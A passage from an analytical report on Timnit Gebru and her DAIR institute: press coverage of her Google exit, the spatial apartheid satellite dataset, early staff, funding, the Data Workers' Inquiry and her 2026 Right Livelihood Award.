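The fullest account of Gebru's career was Billy Perrigo's TIME profile, *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems*, published on 18 January 2022. Perrigo wrote that she "lost her job", described the emails that led up to her departure, and gave both sides' accounts of it. He also included Google's objections to the content of the Stochastic Parrots paper. His other interviewees were sympathetic to Gebru. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, called the paper "essentially canon"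 in the field. Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google in 2019 after helping to organise protests there, said Google's treatment of Gebru showed how threatening her work was.

In March 2022, the Associated Press published an edited interview, *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew*. The AP wrote in its introduction that Google "pushed her out", and did not include Google's version. Gebru said she doubted that the paper would have "made waves" if Google had not fired her. She also called for a law requiring technology companies to prove that their products were not causing harm, as drug companies have to do.

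| Outlet | Word for the exit | Main subject | Google's side | Doubts about DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 2 December 2021 | "dismissed" | Research without corporate or military money | Yes, briefly | Funding, raised by Gebru |
| SiliconANGLE, 2 December 2021 | "terminated" | The new nonprofit and its plans | Yes | None |
| TNW, 2 December 2021 | "fired" | A challenge to Big Tech | No | Smaller budget, described as a possible benefit |
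| Tech Brew, 8 December 2021 | "fired" | The launch and the consulting plan | Noted that Google disputed her version | Funding, raised by Gebru |
| Quartz, December 2021 | "fired" | How Gebru wanted to run DAIR | Declined to comment directly | Tunnel vision |
| TIME, 18 January 2022 | "lost her job" | Gebru's career and allies | Yes | Few studies, small budget |
| Associated Press, 27 March 2022 | "pushed her out" | Harms of AI and regulation | No | None |

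### How much doubt the coverage contained

Olson's Bloomberg column was the only clearly sceptical piece among these articles. She had doubts about grant funding but did not object to what DAIR was trying to do. Perrigo conceded in TIME that DAIR could conduct "only a small handful of studies" and that its money "pales" beside Big Tech's spending, then moved on to Gebru's optimism. TNW asked in its headline whether the lab could challenge Big Tech but never really answered. Most of the other doubts about money came from Gebru herself.

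Perrigo also called DAIR's funding "a novel way of funding AI research", which is hard to accept given the large public and nonprofit share in Gnewuch and Ruas's count. DAIR's founder and aims were unusual, but its reliance on grants was much less so.

The outlets did not agree on what the institute was meant to do, and whether such a small institute could affect the companies depends on its purpose. Quartz described its mission as encouraging technology companies to consider more perspectives when they design products, and TheGrio also emphasised influence on the industry. Gebru told WIRED that she wanted "to show a model for an independent institution". She told the Associated Press that she was now putting more energy into what she wanted to build, because she could not spend all her time "trying to reform other people". Seven people are enough to show that a different kind of institute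 can work, if they can keep it funded, but they can do very little to counterbalance an industry.

TIME did include an example of a small project that changed large companies. Perrigo wrote that Gender Shades forced IBM and Microsoft to update their data sets. That study exposed a specific fault in products that outsiders could test, and the companies could fix it without giving up the business. Changing a company's strategy is harder. Tech Brew noted that, in the months after Gebru's exit, Google announced more work on large language models, despite the attention the dispute had brought to her warnings about them.

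## The first researchers, the first study and the founding plan since 2022

Raesetje Sefala, DAIR's first research fellow, gave the institute a finished study to show at its launch. According to her online CV (Sefala, 2021), her fellowship began in August 2021, four months before DAIR went public. The study predates the fellowship, as Sefala had already worked on the same subject in *Using satellite images and computer vision* (Sefala, 2020) for a master's degree at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg.

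### Mapping spatial apartheid

Apartheid was South Africa's system of racial segregation and discrimination. Under the Group Areas Act of 1950, the government forced Black, Coloured and Indian people out of urban areas and into townships on the outskirts, where they got small plots of uniform size. South Africa repealed its apartheid laws in 1991, but crowded townships still lie beside green, spacious suburbs, a pattern known as spatial apartheid. The pattern is visible in aerial photographs, but comparing thousands of them by eye is impractical. *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) presents a collection of labelled satellite images for training software to tell the neighbourhoods apart.

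They could not take the labels from official maps, because those count both townships and suburbs as "formal residential". The national statistics agency divides the country into 103,576 small areas, most with 100 to 250 households, and assigns each area one of 11 land uses. To separate townships from suburbs, Sefala recruited ten graduate students who had grown up in the country's nine provinces. Each student went through all 1,655 places in the "formal residential" category and marked the ones they believed to be townships, often after asking relatives or people who lived there. The researchers labelled a place a township if three students marked it, or if one did and Wikipedia or other sources confirmed it.

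The researchers then trained a model on these land-use areas and examined its mistakes. It classified 61% of pixels correctly, but mostly because farmland filled more than half of the training data. Cohen's kappa, a better measure, is zero for a model that does no better than chance and one for a perfect model. This model scored 0.015, partly because land set aside for a factory or a shop may still be an empty field.

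To find the actual buildings, the researchers added the locations of 12.5 million structures, which the electricity company Eskom and a state research council had mapped from satellite images. They drew a circle around each point, large enough to cover an average suburban house and its yard, and gave it the land use of the area it fell in. Everything outside the circles became background. Kappa rose to 0.63. Many of the remaining errors were between types that look alike from above, such as farmhouses and smallholdings, so the researchers merged the classes into four, which raised kappa to 0.76:

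- wealthy neighbourhoods (suburbs, smallholdings and farms)
- non-wealthy neighbourhoods (townships, informal settlements, villages and collective living quarters)
- non-residential buildings, such as shops and factories
- background, meaning all land without buildings, which makes up almost 98% of the pixels

The full dataset has 6,768 images covering the country every year from 2006 to 2017. Only the 550 images from 2011 have labels, because the land-use areas date from that year. The paper gives their resolution as 10 metres per pixel in the text and 2.5 metres in a caption. The second figure must be right, since at 10 metres the 550 images would cover about 20 times the area of South Africa.

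Sefala and colleagues compare their small budget with the $1.3 million that an American conservation group spent mapping an area about a seventh as large. The comparison is a little flattering, because they could reuse a census map and a building survey that others had paid for. But no public dataset had previously separated wealthy from non-wealthy neighbourhoods across the country, and the students' local knowledge made it possible to do so.

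The labels also worked in places the model had not been trained on. When the researchers trained the model on eight provinces and tested it on the ninth, kappa averaged 0.77. The model did worst on non-residential buildings. In the test on Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, it recognised only 58% of them and often mistook the rest for wealthy neighbourhoods or background.

### Land use in Gauteng, 2011 to 2017

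To show what the dataset could do, Sefala and colleagues estimated how Gauteng changed between 2011 and 2017. They took a model trained on the 2011 images, ran it on the 2017 images and compared its output with the 2011 labels. About 90% of vacant land stayed vacant. Of the vacant land that developers built on, about 60% became wealthy neighbourhoods and about 30% non-wealthy ones. This fits another study they cite, which found that wealthy formal housing dominated construction in the province and that shopping malls spread by 106% between 2001 and 2016.

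The researchers called these results preliminary. They had no labels for 2017, so they could not measure the model's accuracy for that year, and the images from the two years differed in resolution. Their numbers also imply that only about 45% of the wealthy pixels of 2011 were still wealthy in 2017, but suburbs do not disappear that fast. Because the researchers compared the model's predictions for 2017 with labels for 2011, every mistake by the model counted as a change on the ground. Running the model on both years would have removed some of this error.

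The 60% figure may have the same problem. If the model again misclassified commercial buildings as wealthy housing, it would have counted some of the new malls as suburbs. The figure also measures land, and suburban plots are much larger than township plots, so the 30% could house more people than the 60%. The general direction is plausible, mainly because the other study supports it, but the percentages are too uncertain to use in an argument about housing policy.

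The categories also limit the study. "Wealthy" describes a type of neighbourhood, checked against property prices, rather than its residents' income. Some township households have become wealthy since apartheid, and the model would not detect them unless the whole area began to look different. The images also contain no information about race. The researchers suggested adding census data to find out who lives where.

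DAIR offers the dataset free for non-commercial use, but people have to request it through a form. The researchers feared that insurers, lenders or armed forces would use the images against the communities in them. At DAIR's first anniversary event in December 2022, Sefala, who grew up in a township, presented the work as something residents could use to demand better services. DAIR's report on the event describes this as a future use.

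Google helped pay for the study by giving Sefala a research award and computing credits. The chipmaker Nvidia co-sponsored a prize that came with a graphics processor, and South African public bodies and DAIR itself also provided support. One of the co-authors, Nyalleng Moorosi, worked at Google Research at the time. These ties give little reason to doubt the findings, since Google had no obvious stake in them, and much of the work came before DAIR existed. But they do show how hard it was, even for DAIR's founding researchers, to do this kind of work without company money.

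### The first hires

The next two researchers came from Gebru's old team. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who studies the data used to build AI, and Dylan Baker, a software engineer, left Google together in February 2022, though some later accounts mistakenly say February 2023. *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022) explains their reasons in two resignation letters, and Hanna's gives 2 February 2022 as her last day. Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2022) quotes her announcement that she would start at DAIR the next day as director of research. Baker became a research engineer there.

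Three more fellows had joined by December 2022, when they presented their work at the anniversary event:

- Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Hannover in Germany, co-founded Lesan, a start-up that builds translation software for Amharic and Tigrinya. He works for DAIR part-time.
- Meron Estefanos is a radio journalist and refugee advocate who co-founded a commission on Eritrean refugees in Stockholm. She has spent 17 years negotiating the release of kidnapped refugees.
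- Adrienne Williams became an organiser in 2018 while teaching at a charter school owned by a technology company, and expanded that work in 2020 after delivering parcels for Amazon.

With Gebru and Sefala, that makes seven people, the number Gebru had planned for the end of the first year, though there may have been others who did not present.

DAIR chose Estefanos and Williams for experience that few academics have. Williams estimated that each Amazon driver loses thousands of dollars a year through unpaid meetings, time spent on corrective tasks from a monitoring app, and penalties from AI-powered cameras in their vans. As a former driver, she knows which unpaid time to count, but she also campaigns against Amazon, so an independent check of her method would be useful. Estefanos described how calls on Facebook and Twitter to injure her led to eight attacks in one evening. Her experience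 is directly relevant to Gebru's plan to study how social media companies handle dangerous content in countries such as Ethiopia.

DAIR later appointed a similar mix of people. Moorosi came from Google. Krystal Kauffman organises workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Kathleen Siminyu works on language technology for African languages, and Milagros Miceli and Adio Dinika study the labour behind AI systems.

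### Size and location

By its second anniversary, in December 2023, DAIR counted 16 people on three continents. In November 2025, its staff page listed 13 staff members and fellows, six students, and five advisers or academic associates, including Emily Bender, Gebru's co-author on the Stochastic Parrots paper. These totals are hard to compare because DAIR did not explain whom it had included in the 16. The staff page was also partly out of date, since it still described one student as about to graduate and another as about to start a doctorate. But the institute seems to have grown quickly for two years and then more or less stopped, which is roughly what Gebru wanted in the long run, though not at the start.

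DAIR has kept its promise to be distributed. It has staff in North America, Europe and Africa, and many of them met in person for the first time at a retreat in Costa Rica in December 2022. But its leadership is less spread out than its researchers. DAIR's *Communications Lead* (2026), a job notice from that March, describes a fully remote institute but requires at least five hours of overlap with working hours on both US coasts, so that the hire can work closely with senior staff. Nobody keeping ordinary office hours in Africa could meet that condition. The notice covers only one job, but it suggests that the institute's daily management follows American working hours.

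### Legal status and money

DAIR began as a project of its fiscal sponsor, Code for Science and Society. The sponsor's projects are usually legally part of it, and it employs their staff and runs their payroll. At the end of 2024, DAIR announced "a new, independent operating structure". The MacArthur Foundation's page *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists a 2025 grant made directly to DAIR in Oakland, California. By June 2026, Code for Science and Society's *Projects* page no longer included DAIR. DAIR therefore seems to have become a separate organisation, although no tax return in its own name appears to be public.

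That also means DAIR's total budget is unknown. Code for Science and Society's *Audited Financial Statements* (2022) combine the finances of all its projects. The money it held for them rose from $3.8 million to $6.6 million in the year to June 2022, the year in which DAIR launched, but the accounts do not show how much of the increase belonged to DAIR.

After the first renewals in 2023, MacArthur and Ford together gave DAIR about $1 million a year. The 2026 job notice offered a salary of $125,000 to $135,000, and 16 full-time employees at that salary would have cost about twice what the two grants provided. DAIR must have had other donors, lower salaries or many part-time staff, and probably some combination of these.

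The 2025 MacArthur grant is for $800,000 over 22 months, again for general operations. It is the longer commitment Gebru lacked in 2023, but it comes to about $436,000 a year, 11% less than the previous grant's annual rate. MacArthur has now awarded DAIR $2.25 million in all.

In 2021, the MacArthur Foundation described DAIR's research as being for marginalised communities, "with a focus on the needs of Black people". Its later descriptions omit that focus and list three areas of work: supplying data that marginalised groups can use to argue for change, developing research methods that do not exploit communities, and imagining different technological futures. Sefala's dataset fits the first area well. The change may reflect a broader programme or just different wording in a grant application.

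There is little sign of the consulting income Gebru had planned. In the year to June 2022, all of the sponsor's projects earned $684,410 from contracts, almost three-quarters of it from software development and about $182,000 from "training and other". If DAIR's consulting income went through the sponsor's books and did not count as development, it was at most $182,000 in DAIR's first months, and probably far less. Code for Science and Society's *2024 annual report* (2024) puts contract income across the sponsor's projects at $2.2 million in the year to June 2024, but again gives no figure for DAIR. In September 2025, DAIR still said on its website that it was "figuring out if there are services we can provide in the future". Four years after its launch, DAIR still seems to have depended on donors.

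### Data workers as researchers

In 2024 DAIR began the Data Workers' Inquiry with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University, both in Berlin. Data workers label the examples that AI systems learn from, or remove violent and abusive posts from social media. Miceli had studied them for years through interviews and fieldwork. In the inquiry, 15 data workers from four continents chose their own research questions and investigated their own industry.

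This is closer to DAIR's idea of community-rooted research than Sefala's study was. The students who labelled townships contributed knowledge that the researchers lacked, but the researchers had already decided what to ask. Data workers who set the questions can raise problems that an outsider would not think of. But 15 volunteers are not a representative sample, so they can establish that a practice exists at a particular company, not how common it is across the industry.

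The project reached people outside research fairly quickly. Participants testified before the European Parliament in 2024, and the American television programme 60 Minutes covered some of the issues they had raised. By 2026, 35 workers from 13 countries had taken part, according to Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Data Workers’ Inquiry receives Award of Distinction at Prix Ars Electronica 2026* (2026). The Prix Ars Electronica honours work combining art, technology and society. Its jury praised the project for giving workers control of the research, which is a judgement on the project's design more than on the accuracy of its findings.

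DAIR has campaigned against the low pay of data workers, so it matters whether it pays the people it studies. Its newsletter summaries of the inquiry do not mention payment, and the main text of Sefala's paper does not mention paying the ten students. DAIR has given formal positions to some people from affected groups, including Williams and Kauffman. But it has not published what fellows earn, so outsiders cannot judge how well it follows its principle of non-exploitative research.

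### The memoir and the Right Livelihood Award

According to NISO's undated biography, *Dr. Timnit Gebru*, Gebru was writing a book called *The View from Somewhere*. The title is a response to the "view from nowhere" she rejects and may be an earlier name for her memoir, *Deep Unlearning*.

On 30 September 2026, Gebru received one of four Right Livelihood Awards, an international prize for work on urgent social and environmental problems. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology rooted in "lived experience", language very close to DAIR's at its launch. Two of the other awards went to organisations, but Gebru received hers as an individual, and the citation does not name DAIR. She had wanted an institute that did not depend on one person. DAIR's staff and research now extend well beyond her,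 but its public reputation still depends largely on hers.
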